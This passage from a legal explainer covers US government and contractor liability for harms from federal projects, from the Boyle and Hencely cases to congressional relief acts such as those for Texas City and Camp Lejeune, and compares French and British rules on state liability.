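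GEO tried to appeal before trial, arguing that it shared the government's immunity. On February 25, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *GEO Group v. Menocal* that it could not appeal that early, and no justice disagreed with the result. Justice Elena Kagan explained that *Yearsley* gives a contractor a way to show it acted lawfully, not a right to avoid trial. A contractor that loses this argument early must therefore wait until the case ends to appeal, which gives it a reason to settle.

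### The helicopter hatch

In April 1983 a Marine helicopter crashed off Virginia Beach. The copilot, David Boyle, survived the impact but drowned because he could not get out. His father sued Sikorsky, the manufacturer, because the escape hatch opened outward, against the pressure of the water. A jury awarded him $725,000, but an appeals court ruled for Sikorsky.

The justices voted five to four to recognize a defense for military suppliers in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp* (1988). No statute provided one. Justice Scalia based it on the discretionary-function exception, because choosing a military design means weighing safety against combat effectiveness. If juries could make suppliers pay for the government's choices, he reasoned, suppliers would raise their prices and the government would bear the cost anyway. A supplier is not liable under state law for a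 design defect in military equipment if it meets three conditions:

1. The United States approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the government about any dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

The first two conditions are supposed to ensure that an official considered the feature that caused the injury. Scalia added the third so that suppliers would not gain by hiding risks.

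He contrasted the hatch with an air conditioner. Suppose the government orders one with a certain cooling capacity but does not say how to build it, and state law requires a safety feature. The manufacturer can include the feature and still fulfill the contract, so state law applies. State law also applies if an official orders standard helicopters by model number and their hatches happen to open outward, because the government has not shown a particular interest in that kind of hatch.

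The defense also applies when the victims are civilians. The lower court had derived it from the Feres doctrine, which covers only service members. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that basis partly because it would have let civilians sue a manufacturer over the noise of fighter engines the military had ordered. A homeowner like Nelms would therefore have trouble recovering damages from the company that designed a supersonic plane to the Air Force's specifications.

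Justice Brennan objected in dissent that Congress had considered several bills to protect contractors and passed none. He also warned that approval might be "a rubber stamp" from an official who never noticed the defect. This is a serious problem for Scalia's reasoning because the defense exists to protect the government's decisions, and an official can approve a detailed drawing without deciding anything about the hatch. Scalia's argument about prices does not justify the defense on its own, since the air conditioner's manufacturer would also raise its prices to cover lawsuits.

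### The bombing at Bagram

On Veterans Day 2016, Ahmad Nayeb was walking toward a 5K race at Bagram Airfield, an American base in Afghanistan, when Army Specialist Winston Hencely tried to question him. Nayeb detonated a suicide vest, killing five people and wounding 17. Hencely, who was 20, suffered a fractured skull and brain injuries that left him permanently disabled. The Army concluded that he had probably prevented a much greater tragedy.

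Nayeb was a Taliban operative who worked in the base's vehicle yard for a subcontractor of Fluor, an American company. A military program called "Afghan First" required contractors to hire as many Afghans as possible. The military approved Nayeb even though it knew about his past involvement with the Taliban. But Fluor was responsible for supervising him, and base policy required an escort to keep him in constant view whenever he left his work site.

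Army investigators found Fluor primarily responsible for the attack. Its supervisors did not clearly understand who was in charge of Nayeb. They kept him on even though he slept on the job and left his work area without a reason. They also let him borrow tools he did not need for his job, which he used to make the bomb. Fluor relied on a sign-out sheet kept by another Afghan employee instead of escorting Nayeb to the exit after his shift. On the day of the attack, nobody noticed for nearly an hour that he had not left.

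Hencely could not sue the government, so he sued Fluor in South Carolina for negligence. He lost in the Fourth Circuit, which held that federal law displaces state tort claims against a contractor that takes part in combatant activities under military command. The judges derived this rule from the combatant-activities exception and applied it even to a contractor that had disobeyed the military.

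The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that rule 6–3 on April 22, 2026. Justice Thomas, writing for the majority, found nothing in the Constitution or any statute that barred the suit. The combatant-activities exception protects the government, not its contractors. *Boyle* did not help Fluor because it protects a contractor only when the government directed the conduct the victim is suing over. The Army had told Fluor to hire Afghans, but it had not told Fluor to leave Nayeb unsupervised or lend him tools.

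Fluor and the Trump administration also argued that the Constitution keeps states out of war. Thomas answered that American courts had long heard tort claims arising from wars. In 1804 the Court held a Navy captain liable for seizing a Danish ship, although he had acted on orders, because those orders exceeded the President's authority. Thomas added that the Defense Department had warned contractors in 2008 that they could be liable for their employees' negligence.

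Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh, dissented. He argued that the Constitution gives war powers exclusively to the federal government, and that this suit would require a court to judge military policy. Fluor planned to blame the military for letting Nayeb onto the base, so it might demand sensitive documents and cross-examine commanders. The government might then have to invoke the state secrets privilege to keep that information out of court. Alito also feared that contractors would weigh military orders against the risk of a lawsuit.

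Thomas has the better argument about existing law, since Fluor could not point to an order that conflicted with its duty to supervise Nayeb. Alito's concern about the trial is harder to dismiss. He noted that under South Carolina law, Fluor might have to pay all of Hencely's compensatory damages even if the military was partly to blame, so Fluor has a strong reason to examine what the military did. But hearing evidence about a military decision interferes with that decision less than making someone pay for its consequences, and Congress can protect contractors if the trials cause trouble. It has already protected contractors that carry out atomic weapons tests.

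### What a contractor must answer for now

In the earlier example, a federal agency ran the rocket-fuel plant. If a company runs it instead and its technician skips a valve test that the government's manual requires, the neighbors can sue the company for negligence. The company has no contractor defense because it didn't follow the government's instructions, and after *Hencely* this would be true even if the plant were on a base in a war zone.

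Whether the neighbors can sue over the safety margin depends on who chose it. If federal engineers ordered the company to put the tanks half a mile from the nearest house, the company can argue that it was only following orders. If the contract said nothing about distance and the company chose half a mile to save money, it resembles the air conditioner's manufacturer, and the neighbors can sue. They could not have sued the agency for the same choice, so hiring a contractor can leave the public with more legal protection than a government-run plant would.

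The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor Operating in a Combat* (2026) notes that the decision also invalidated broad tests in other federal appeals courts, including the D.C. and Third Circuits. Some contractors in war zones may still be protected from suits. The companies that built Aegis, for example, might have a defense under *Boyle* if the Navy approved the features that the families of Flight 655 blamed. Fogarty's finding that the system worked as designed would help them.

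The majority assumed, without deciding, that the government's interest in combat can displace state law. It also endorsed a test of whether the conduct "can reasonably be considered the military's own conduct or decision," which is easier to apply to a direct order than to a commander who watches a contractor do something dangerous and says nothing. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could settle such questions by extending contractors' protection, limiting it to those that follow specific commands, or ruling it out.

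### Can a careful contractor be strictly liable?

Suppose the company performs every test and a tank bursts anyway because of a flaw nobody could have found. If the government ran the plant, the neighbors would have no tort claim and probably no takings claim. But *Laird* does not protect the company, because it limits only suits against the United States. If state law treats making rocket fuel as an abnormally dangerous activity, the neighbors may be able to recover from the company without proving negligence, as the Roseville victims could from the railroad.

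The company's best answer is *Yearsley*. The government ordered the company to make a dangerous fuel, and strict liability would make it pay just for doing so. The neighbors could reply that the government ordered fuel, not an explosion, and that the company could pay them without breaking its contract. Their position fits *Boyle* well, because Sikorsky could not have installed a different hatch without departing from its specifications. But a duty to pay would still make the fuel more expensive for the government, which was one of Scalia's reasons for recognizing the defense.

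The Supreme Court has not resolved this conflict. The contractor's argument is strongest when the harm was the expected result of the work the government ordered, as it was with the dikes. It is weaker when the contractor chose the method or the harm came from an accident. For military equipment, *Boyle* bars the claim if the government approved a precise design and that design caused the harm, even if state law would not require proof of fault.

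A manufacturing defect is different from a design defect. Air Force Major John Bailey died in 1987 in an F-4D fighter made by McDonnell Douglas, and his widow alleged both kinds. The trial judge ruled for the company on both claims under the contractor defense. Judge Barksdale's opinion for the Fifth Circuit in *Bailey v. McDonnell Douglas Corp* (1993) reversed the ruling on the manufacturing claim. The distinction makes sense under *Boyle*'s second condition, because a part that does not match the specifications is not the part the government approved. The distinction matters for strict liability because product law often makes a manufacturer pay for a manufacturing defect however careful it was.

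Congress can also bar suits against contractors. The statute on atomic weapons tests, which Thomas cited in *Hencely*, turns claims against the testing contractors into FTCA claims against the government. Victims then face the same fault requirement and exceptions as they would if federal employees had run the test.

### The Agent Orange bill

A company that pays victims will usually want the government to reimburse it. In *Hercules, Inc. v. United States* (1996), the U.S. Supreme Court denied reimbursement to two chemical manufacturers, Hercules and the Wm. T. Thompson Company, which had made Agent Orange under government contracts between 1964 and 1968. The military prescribed the formula and told them to identify the contents of the drums only with an orange band.

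Vietnam veterans later sued nine manufacturers over illnesses they blamed on dioxin, a toxic byproduct in the herbicide. In May 1984, hours before trial, the companies agreed to pay $180 million. Hercules contributed about $18.8 million and Thompson about $3.1 million, and together they spent over $9 million more on their defense. Nearly 300 people had refused to join the class action, and an appeals court held that the contractor defense barred their claims.

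Hercules and Thompson argued that the government had implicitly accepted responsibility for what happened if they followed its specifications. Thompson added that the government had forced it to make the herbicide under threat of fines and knew more about the hazards than the company did. Chief Justice Rehnquist, writing for six justices, rejected both arguments. He held that when the government supplies specifications, it promises only that a contractor who follows them can do the job, not that it will pay people whom the product later injures.

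Rehnquist also doubted that any contracting officer would have made such an open-ended promise, because the Anti-Deficiency Act forbids officials to commit money that Congress has not appropriated. Congress had also passed detailed laws on when agencies may offer indemnity, and those laws would be unnecessary if courts could infer a promise of indemnity from the circumstances.

Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Justice O'Connor, thought the companies should have a chance to prove their case. He pointed out that in 1964 the executive order and regulations on defense contracts did not yet contain detailed indemnity procedures, and that officials had sometimes approved capped indemnity promises. His best argument was that if the government knew of a danger and the companies did not, they could not have charged more to cover it or bought insurance. Rehnquist replied that the Anti-Deficiency Act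 applies to capped promises too. That answers Breyer's point about caps, but forcing a company to take a risk while hiding how large it is would still be unfair.

When the companies appealed to fairness, the U.S. Supreme Court noted that the veterans could not recover from the government either, which shows only that the government had avoided paying both groups.

### Promises in writing

A contractor is in a much better position if the government has expressly promised to indemnify it. Public Law 85-804, passed in 1958, lets the President authorize defense contracts that other laws would not allow. Since 1971, the rules under that law have expressly provided for indemnity against risks that a contract defines as "unusually hazardous or nuclear." The government can promise more than Congress has already appropriated, and the indemnity covers losses that insurance does not.

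Such an agreement can make the government pay for harm without fault. If a state court holds the rocket-fuel company strictly liable, the company can ask the government to reimburse it under the contract, and *Laird* does not prevent this because the company's request is not a tort claim. But the agency has to agree to the indemnity, and the neighbors still have to win against the company. If the company defeats their claim by showing that it followed orders, the government has nothing to reimburse.

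The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 goes further. It is best known for covering commercial reactors, but it also requires the Department of Energy to indemnify contractors whose work could cause a nuclear accident, including the companies that run its weapons laboratories. The indemnity also protects subcontractors and others who may be liable, even if they were careless. In 2005, Congress set the limit at $10 billion per accident in the United States and required regular adjustments for inflation, which put it at roughly $16 billion today. The limit also caps the total victims can recover, although Congress has promised to consider paying more after a larger accident.

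The Act makes it easier for victims to win after an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence," meaning a substantial release of radiation beyond the site that causes, or will probably cause, substantial damage there. Contractors then cannot argue that they were careful or that the victim was at fault. They also cannot object that a claim is late if the victim sued within three years of discovering the injury and its cause. A victim still has to prove that the accident caused the injury, which would be as hard for cancer as it was in the fallout cases.

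The combined effect is close to strict liability at federal expense. A neighbor of a weapons laboratory could recover from the contractor without proving negligence, and the Department of Energy would pay. The same neighbor would lose an FTCA suit if federal employees had run the laboratory with equal care.

This protection depends on an official finding that the accident was serious enough. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which makes that finding for commercial reactors, decided that the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania did not qualify. The Secretary of Energy, whose department would have to pay, makes the finding for the weapons laboratories, and no court can review that decision. Without the finding, victims have to meet whatever standard of fault ordinary tort law sets.

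## What has Congress paid by special law?

Congress can pay people whom the courts have turned away. A relief act is a special statute that pays the victims of a particular disaster or program, and Congress can write one that requires no proof of fault and sets aside the FTCA's exceptions. It eventually passed such acts for the people of Texas City, for many who lived downwind of the Nevada tests, and for families who drank contaminated water at Camp Lejeune. The Texas City victims waited eight years and the other two groups waited decades, but Congress acted within ten weeks after the National Park Service accidentally burned down part of Los Alamos.

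### Texas City

Clark Thompson, who represented nearby Galveston in the House, had volunteered during the Texas City disaster. He began pressing for a special act for the victims after the Supreme Court ruled against them in June 1953. A House subcommittee held three days of hearings that November, and Senate hearings followed in August 1954 and in May and June 1955. Committees of both houses had issued reports by the end of 1954, but Congress did not pass an act that year. According to HeinOnline, legislators were especially troubled that the government seemed unwilling to help its own citizens when they had died in an effort to help people abroad.

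President Eisenhower signed the relief act on August 12, 1955. In *Public Law 378* (1955), Congress accepted the "compassionate responsibility of the United States" for the losses, which was not an admission of legal fault. It gave the claims to the Secretary of the Army, whose department had run the fertilizer program. He could decide only whether the explosions had caused a loss, how much to pay and who should receive it. The 80 allegations of negligence and the Army's discretion no longer affected whether a claim was paid.

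Congress limited the cost in other ways. It capped payments at $25,000 each for a death, an injury and property. The Army had to subtract any insurance money a claimant had received, except life insurance, and could not reimburse the insurers. Claimants had to have sued before April 25, 1950, unless they had a legal excuse, such as having been a child at the time. Lawyers could take no more than 10 percent.

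The journalist Milton MacKaye, who visited the town two years later, reports in *Death on the Water Front* that the Army sent 38 officers, whom residents at first distrusted. In a little more than a year, the officers processed 1,755 cases and made 1,394 awards totaling almost $17 million, an average of about $12,200. The largest award, $49,000, went to a family whose father had died, whose mother had spent a long time in the hospital, and whose property was heavily damaged.

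The victims had claimed about $200 million, a figure also given in the ABA Journal's *April 16, 1947*, so they received about 8.5 percent of it. That percentage makes the act look less generous than it was, because the $200 million included large claims by insurance companies. Insurers had paid out around $50 million, according to The Portal to Texas History. If all of that was in the lawsuits, the victims' own claims came to $150 million and they received about 11 percent. People also tend to sue for more than a court would award. Elizabeth Dalehite's case is a better comparison because a judge had valued it. He awarded her and her son $75,000 for Captain Dalehite's death, and the Army could pay at most a third of that for a death.

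The $17 million did not settle every claim. *Public Law 86-381* (1959) required the Army to reopen claims over deaths and serious permanent disabilities, even if the claimant had signed a release or had never sued. It also allowed claims from disabled brothers and sisters who had depended entirely on someone who died. The FTCA was supposed to replace private bills for individual claims, but 27 years after the explosions, *For the relief of Mrs. Rita Petermann Brown* (1974) paid a New Orleans woman $12,500 on a Texas City claim.

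Congress reused the model after an explosion at an ordnance plant in Bowie County, Texas, in July 1963. It again capped each claim at $25,000, although prices had risen since 1955.

### A dam and two fires

Later disasters brought faster and more generous acts. On June 5, 1976, the Teton Dam in Idaho failed while its reservoir was filling for the first time. The flood killed 11 people and wrecked several towns. The Bureau of Reclamation, a federal agency, had designed the dam, and a lawsuit would have faced the discretionary-function exception and possibly the government's separate immunity for flood damage. Congress provided $200 million in July and passed a full claims act in September. Victims did not have to show why the dam had failed. By the time the program closed in 1987, the government had paid $322 million on about 7,500 claims.

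In May 2000 the National Park Service lit a fire to clear brush at Bandelier National Monument in New Mexico. Wind drove it into Los Alamos, where more than 400 families lost their homes. The Cerro Grande Fire Assistance Act, which became law on July 13, offered compensation for actual losses without proof of negligence. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) ran the program, which started with $455 million for claims. Victims could seek compensation under the Act or sue under the FTCA, but not both. Those who disagreed with FEMA's decision could go to arbitration or to a federal judge, a right the Texas City victims did not have.

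In September 2022, Congress used this act as the model for a law compensating victims of the Hermit's Peak/Calf Canyon fire. Less than six months earlier, two fires set by the Forest Service had escaped and merged into the largest wildfire in New Mexico's recorded history. Congress has since raised the compensation fund to $5.45 billion. Passing the law quickly did not ensure prompt payment, however. FEMA did not publish its final rules until August 2023, more than sixteen months after the first fire escaped, and many rural families had to document burned fences, timber and wells before they could rebuild.

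### Accepting liability before the harm

Congress passed the swine flu act before anyone was hurt. Early in 1976, health officials feared an epidemic and planned to vaccinate almost the whole country. The manufacturers' insurers would not cover the risk of lawsuits, so the companies would not supply the vaccine. That August, about seven weeks before the first vaccinations, Congress made the United States the only defendant in suits over injuries caused by the manufacturers and other program participants.

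Victims had to follow the FTCA's procedures, but Congress changed the Act's liability rules for their claims. They could rely on any theory state law would have allowed against the manufacturer, including strict liability, and the government could not use the discretionary-function exception to defend what the manufacturer had done. Four years earlier, *Laird* had held that the FTCA's wording rules out strict liability, but Congress allowed it by statute when it needed the manufacturers' cooperation.

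Officials stopped the swine flu vaccination program in December 1976, after some vaccinated people developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. The expected epidemic never came. In 1978 the government announced that people with the syndrome would not have to prove negligence, but they still had to prove that the vaccine had caused it, and some spent years in court over that question. More than 4,000 people filed claims, and the government paid roughly $90 million, a small part of what they had asked for.

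### Fallout and uranium

For people downwind of the Nevada nuclear tests, causation was the hardest thing to prove. Congress apologized and largely removed that problem in the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act of 1990. Someone who had lived in a listed county for long enough during the tests and later developed a listed cancer received $50,000, without having to prove that fallout had caused it. Test participants, including veterans whom the Feres doctrine kept out of court, could receive $75,000, and uranium miners could receive $100,000.

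The act came 28 years after the last open-air test at issue in *Allen*, and many of the victims had died by then. Payments also depended on later Congresses to fund and renew the program. The fund ran short in 2000, and the Justice Department had to send some successful claimants letters promising to pay them when it had the money. In June 2024 the program stopped taking claims because Congress had let it expire. By then it had awarded more than $2.6 billion to about 40,000 people.

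Congress revived the program in July 2025, as part of a large tax and spending law, and raised the payment to downwinders to $100,000. Adjusted for inflation, this is less than the original $50,000 in 1990. The new version covers New Mexico's downwinders for the first time, almost 80 years after the first atomic bomb exploded in the state. It also covers people who lived near waste from the Manhattan Project in parts of Missouri, Tennessee, Kentucky and Alaska. It still excludes Guam, whose residents had also campaigned for inclusion. New claims are due by the end of 2027.

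### Camp Lejeune

From the 1950s into the 1980s, industrial solvents contaminated the drinking water at Camp Lejeune, a Marine Corps base in North Carolina. Courts relied on the Feres doctrine, the discretionary-function exception and a state deadline to reject earlier lawsuits. The Camp Lejeune Justice Act of 2022 removed all three obstacles. A claimant must have been exposed to the water for at least 30 days between August 1953 and the end of 1987, and must show that a causal link with the illness is at least as likely as not. That is slightly easier than meeting the usual civil standard, which requires the link to be more likely than not.

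Unlike most relief acts, the Camp Lejeune Justice Act sends people to court if they cannot settle, and the number of claims has overwhelmed the system. People have filed more than 408,500 claims, according to WHQR's *Federal court rejects Camp Lejeune settlement calculation challenge as documentation backlog grows* (2026). By September 18, 2026, the government had offered $1.1 billion and paid $879 million, according to Justice Department figures in Weston's *First Camp Lejeune Justice Act trial ends* (2026). The payments average about $2,150 per claim filed. The first trial ended in October 2026, four years after the act, and the judge had given no date for a ruling.

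The government offers a faster route called the Elective Option, which pays a set amount based on the illness and the length of exposure. Most people cannot use it with the documents they have submitted. More than 95 percent of the claims the Navy had reviewed lacked the necessary documents, according to a court filing reported in Weston's *Camp Lejeune settlement dispute deepens over military records* (2026). Some of those claims may be weak, since filing is free and has a deadline, which encourages people to apply before gathering evidence. But the records are often 40 to 70 years old, and federal agencies hold many of them.

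James Foster, a lawyer with more than 700 clients, says the government has credited some of them with less time on the base than their certified military records show. In October 2026 a judge denied his request for a hearing because disputes affecting many claimants have to go through the lawyers leading the litigation. The following month, the Justice Department said it was not reconsidering its decisions under the Elective Option, as WHQR's *DOJ says it will not reconsider Camp Lejeune Elective Option determinations* (2026) reported. Claimants who think an offer is wrong can refuse it and keep suing, but those who are sick may die before their cases end. A deadline for working out a wider settlement had also passed without a public announcement.

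Camp Lejeune victims who settle can receive far more than earlier victims did. The Justice Department paid Lori Freshwater $400,000 for her mother's death, according to Roll Call's *Settlement of Camp Lejeune case shows dilemma facing many victims* (2026). For most of the radiation program's history, the family of a downwinder who died of a listed cancer received $50,000.

### The acts compared

| Harm | Time to statute | Must victims show fault? | Cap | Paid or set aside | Main exclusions |
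|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas City explosions, 1947 | 8 years | No | $25,000 each for death, injury and property | Almost $17 million paid by 1957 | Insurers; most people who had not sued by April 1950 (relaxed in 1959) |
| Teton Dam, 1976 | 3 months | No | None per claim | $322 million paid | Losses not caused by the dam's failure |
| Swine flu vaccine, 1976 | Passed before the harm | Not where state law allowed strict liability | None per claim | Roughly $90 million paid | Punitive damages |
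| Nuclear tests and uranium work, from the 1940s | 28 years after the last open-air Nevada test in *Allen* | No | Fixed sums, at first $50,000 to $100,000 | More than $2.6 billion awarded by the 2024 lapse | Unlisted places and illnesses |
| Cerro Grande fire, 2000 | 10 weeks | No | None per claim | $455 million set aside at first | Punitive damages; people who chose to sue |
| Hermit's Peak/Calf Canyon fire, 2022 | Under 6 months | No | None per claim | $5.45 billion set aside | Punitive damages; people who chose to sue |
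| Camp Lejeune water, 1950s to 1980s | About 37 years after the worst wells closed | No | None in court; set sums under the Elective Option | $879 million paid by September 2026 | Under 30 days' exposure; claims after August 2024 |

The amounts are in the dollars of their time, so the early payments were worth more than they look.

### The Military Claims Act

The Military Claims Act, the domestic counterpart of the Foreign Claims Act, is a standing law that lets the armed forces pay for deaths, injuries and property damage arising from their noncombat activities, even when nobody was careless. These victims do not have to wait for Congress to act. If an Army crew carefully blasts rock but still cracks a neighbor's foundation, the Army can pay for the repair under this act, although a lawsuit would fail under *Laird*.

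When the Air Force began flying supersonic bombers over American cities, it used the act to handle complaints about sonic booms. On April 9, 1965, a car fell on William Ward while he was working on it. He blamed a boom from one of two supersonic training flights over the Pittsburgh area that day. In *Ward v. United States* (1971), Judge McCune of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania explained that an Air Force regulation directed staff to settle such claims without regard to fault. They only had to determine whether a boom had caused the damage.

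Ward's claim failed only because the Air Force investigated and concluded that a boom had not caused his injury. He had filed a lawsuit in 1967 and put it on hold while the Air Force considered his claim. When he returned to court in 1971, McCune dismissed the suit under the discretionary-function exception, holding that the Air Force's willingness to pay without fault under one statute did not make it liable under the other. Nobody outside the Air Force ever decided whether a boom had knocked the car down. Likewise, an Air Force engineer decided that booms had not cracked Jim Nick Nelms's walls.

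The act's main weakness is that the service accused of causing the harm also decides whether it did, and by statute its decision is "final and conclusive." A claimant can appeal within the service, but courts have generally refused to review the merits, so even a claimant with good evidence has no way to challenge the service's engineers before someone independent. There is some case for leaving the decision to the service, since an Air Force engineer may well know more about sonic booms than a judge does, and people are quick to blame an old crack on a loud noise.

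The act also does not cover combat, or injuries to service members and military employees on the job. It covers only harm caused by the armed forces and the Defense Department's civilian staff, so a family harmed by a nearby Energy Department laboratory could not use it. The cap was $15,000 when Ward applied. The military can now pay up to $100,000 itself and refer any larger amount it approves to the Treasury, under *United States Code · Title 10*. A service could therefore approve large payments after a major accident, but nobody could force it to.

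### Who gets a relief act?

The acts that Congress passed quickly followed visible disasters, such as a burst dam or a burned town, that were plainly caused by a federal project. The victims lived close together and voted for the same few legislators. New Mexico's Pete Domenici chaired the Senate Budget Committee when Los Alamos burned. The Texas City victims had most of these advantages too, but they spent six years in court before Congress paid them, and the government denied throughout that it had been careless.

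Illnesses from fallout and contaminated water appear decades later, look like illnesses with other causes and strike people who have moved away. Jessica Allen, whose mother died of lung cancer at 40, told WHQR that she had learned about the contamination at Camp Lejeune only about two and a half years earlier. People who don't know they are victims cannot lobby for a law. The Marines and their families had also come from all over the country, so no single member of Congress represented most of them.

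A sponsor can help even in the slow cases. Missouri's waste sites entered the radiation program in 2025 after Senator Josh Hawley pushed for two years to include them. Guam was left out, and differences in the medical evidence seem unlikely to explain why.

Victims of a highly visible disaster do not always get compensation from Congress, even when legislators sponsor a bill. In August 2015 a crew working for the Environmental Protection Agency accidentally released about three million gallons of waste from the Gold King Mine in Colorado, which turned the Animas River orange. Senators from the region introduced a bill to compensate the victims, but Congress passed only a narrower measure that covered some of the costs of state, local and tribal governments. Looking only at the acts that passed makes relief seem more likely than it is, and nobody has a full list of the disasters for which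 Congress did nothing.

### Are relief acts a good substitute for a right to sue?

The best argument for special compensation laws is that Congress can fit the rules to the disaster. The *Allen* plaintiffs went through a long trial over which cancers fallout had caused, and those who won then lost on appeal. The radiation program replaced that inquiry with a list of counties and a list of cancers, which a court applying ordinary tort law could not have drawn up. The program must have paid many people who would have become ill anyway, but it did not deny compensation to real victims because they could not prove that fallout had caused their cancers.

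Relief acts can also work quickly once Congress passes them. The Army finished almost all of the Texas City claims in about eighteen months, after six years of litigation had produced nothing, because the cause was obvious and the claimants were already known. Neither is true of Camp Lejeune, where claimants are waiting much like people in an ordinary mass lawsuit.

The delay before Congress acts is a more serious problem than the delay afterward. A family that loses its house and main earner needs money in the first year. After eight years it has already sold its land, gone into debt or relied on relatives, and the Texas City payments included no interest for the wait. The caps also do the most harm to the people who lost most. In 1956, someone with a $10,000 injury could be paid in full, while a worker who could never work again got $25,000 no matter how much he would have earned.

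Congress may not pass a bill without a cap on payments, and $25,000 in 1956 was better for most families than another decade of hearings. This is a fair defense of the legislators who accepted the compromise, but a weaker defense of the system, since the victims had to bargain only because they had no right to be paid.

The hardest objection to answer about compensation by special law is that it treats people unequally. Two families can suffer the same loss from the same kind of federal mistake, and one receives full compensation within a couple of years while the other receives nothing, because of where they lived and who represented them. Critics made the same complaint about private bills before 1946. Relief acts are an improvement because they treat everyone in one disaster more or less alike, but Congress still makes a political choice about which disasters to cover.

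In the swine flu act, Congress settled who would pay, and on what terms, before anyone knew who the victims would be, so the victims' political influence could not affect the outcome. Congress did this because the vaccine makers refused to go ahead without the act. The people of Texas City had no such bargaining power in 1946, when the Army started making fertilizer.

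## Do other legal systems make the state pay without fault?

Some do. French courts have held the state liable without fault for exceptionally dangerous activities since 1919, beginning with a case about a wartime munitions explosion. Britain lets people sue the state on the same terms as they could sue a private person, including under its narrow rules of strict liability. The United States has agreed by treaty to compensate other countries for damage its rockets or satellites cause on the ground, even without proof of fault.

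### The grenades in the fort

In 1915 the French army began storing large quantities of grenades in the Double-Couronne fort, close to homes in a sizeable town. Soldiers constantly moved them in and out to supply the troops at the front. On March 4, 1916, the fort exploded. The Minister of War refused an industrialist's request to pay for his losses, so the industrialist took the case to France's highest administrative court.

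The Conseil d'État (1919) ruled for the industrialist in *Regnault-Desroziers*. It found that the army had handled the grenades with only rudimentary organization, because of military need, and had created risks beyond those neighbors must normally accept. The state was therefore liable for an accident "independently of any fault," unless it resulted from an act of war. Nobody disputed that the army's operations had caused the explosion, so the industrialist only had to prove his losses to the ministry.

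The judges did not have to decide whether the army should have stored the grenades elsewhere. The ruling illustrates Justice Stewart's argument in *Laird* that strict liability leaves such choices to officials.

Liability without fault was also less of a break with tradition in France than it would have been in the United States. French judges long followed the maxim that the sovereign can do no wrong. According to *Section III* (2020), a chapter of a French treatise on administrative law, the maxim kept them from finding the state at fault, but they could still make it pay without blaming it. An older treatise, republished as *Actions en responsabilité pour dommages et pour fautes* (2020), confirms that the administration often had to repair damage it had caused lawfully and without fault. The FTCA, by contrast, allows some claims based on fault but none without it.

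### Was it really insurance?

Maurice Hauriou, a leading French law professor of the time, disliked the decision. In his note on it, republished in 2014 as *Conditions et limites de la responsabilité pour risque*, he pointed out that the court could have ruled for the victims on ordinary grounds. Corneille, the official who advised the judges, had found clear faults in how the army ran the fort. By relying on risk instead, the court had made the state liable for accidents that were nobody's fault, and perhaps for sabotage. Hauriou expected many more munitions depots to explode and worried about the cost.

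Hauriou also argued that liability for risk is really insurance, which a person owes only by contract or statute. When French legislators imposed it on employers for workplace accidents, they limited what each victim could receive. He thought this was a natural trade-off, in which more people receive something but each receives less. He wanted the victims of munitions explosions to be paid, but under a statute, and he cited one from 1921 on damage caused by defense plants.

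Hauriou was right that the ruling matters most when nobody can prove fault, but victims who cannot prove fault are also the ones who most need it. His objection to judges creating the rule is harder to answer, because the judges did not have to balance a budget and set no cap on liability. The objection would be even stronger in the United States, where judges would have to contradict the fault requirement in the Federal Tort Claims Act. It does not apply to a legislature that chooses to accept such liability.

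### From grenades to police guns

The court later extended the rule to other dangerous things. In *Lecomte*, a police officer's shot killed a man who had not been careless. The Conseil d'État (1949) held the state liable even if the police had not been seriously at fault, because they had used weapons that posed exceptional risks to people and property. It added that the harm was more than people should normally have to bear in return for the benefits of a police service.

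In *Thouzellier* (1956), the court applied similar reasoning to a dangerous method. The state had begun giving young offenders more freedom to rehabilitate them, which put people living nearby at greater risk of theft. However, the court refused to treat tear gas as a dangerous thing of this kind in 1956 and again in May 2024, according to a table of case law from Université Paris 1.

The rule would make a large difference to the neighbors of the rocket-fuel plant if a tank burst without anyone's fault. Under *Regnault-Desroziers* they would have a good claim, for injuries as well as property damage, if the plant's risks went beyond what neighbors normally accept. If an enemy missile had hit the tank, the exclusion for acts of war would probably defeat their claim.

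### Equality before public burdens

French courts also make the state pay without fault under a principle called equality before public burdens. It holds that when the state acts for everyone's benefit, one person should not have to bear far more than a fair share of the burden. In 1923 the Conseil d'État applied it to a landowner in Tunisia, then a French protectorate. Judges had ordered the people living on his land to leave, but the government would not send troops to remove them because it feared serious unrest. The Conseil d'État held that the refusal was lawful but that the landowner was still entitled to compensation.

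This resembles the reasoning in the Houston dam cases, but it is not limited to property. According to Université Paris 1, the principle requires harm that is both "abnormal" and "special". Abnormal harm is much worse than the ordinary inconveniences of living in a society, and special harm falls on particular people instead of the public at large. A few extra minutes in traffic because of roadworks would be neither. A disaster that hurt almost everyone in the country might not qualify either, because the harm would not be special. However, victims who could show that the state had created an exceptional risk might not need this principle.

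### Suing the Crown

Until 1947, people in Britain generally could not sue the Crown (the central government) in tort. The *Crown Proceedings Act 1947* made it subject to "all those liabilities in tort" that a private adult would have for the wrongs of employees and for breaching duties as an employer or as an owner or controller of property. The Crown can therefore be strictly liable where a private owner would be, because these words do not limit its liability to "negligent or wrongful" acts.

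That helps victims less than it seems to, because English courts rarely impose strict liability on anyone. Their main rule comes from *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868) and covers dangerous things that escape from someone's land. In *Read v. J. Lyons & Co.* (1946), a shell exploded inside a munitions factory and injured an inspector. She lost because she did not allege negligence and nothing had escaped from the premises. Judges have since said that the rule does not cover personal injury. If a government plant in England exploded through no one's fault, a neighbor might recover for a damaged house but not for a broken leg.

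The 1947 Act has other limits. When a claim depends on what an employee did, the Crown is liable only if the employee would have been liable personally. The Crown also keeps its immunity for the work of judges.

Section 10 kept most claims by service members out of court. It barred claims when one service member on duty killed or injured another, if the government certified that the death or injury counted as service-related for pension purposes. The effect was much like that of the Feres doctrine, but Parliament had written the bar into the statute and could remove it.

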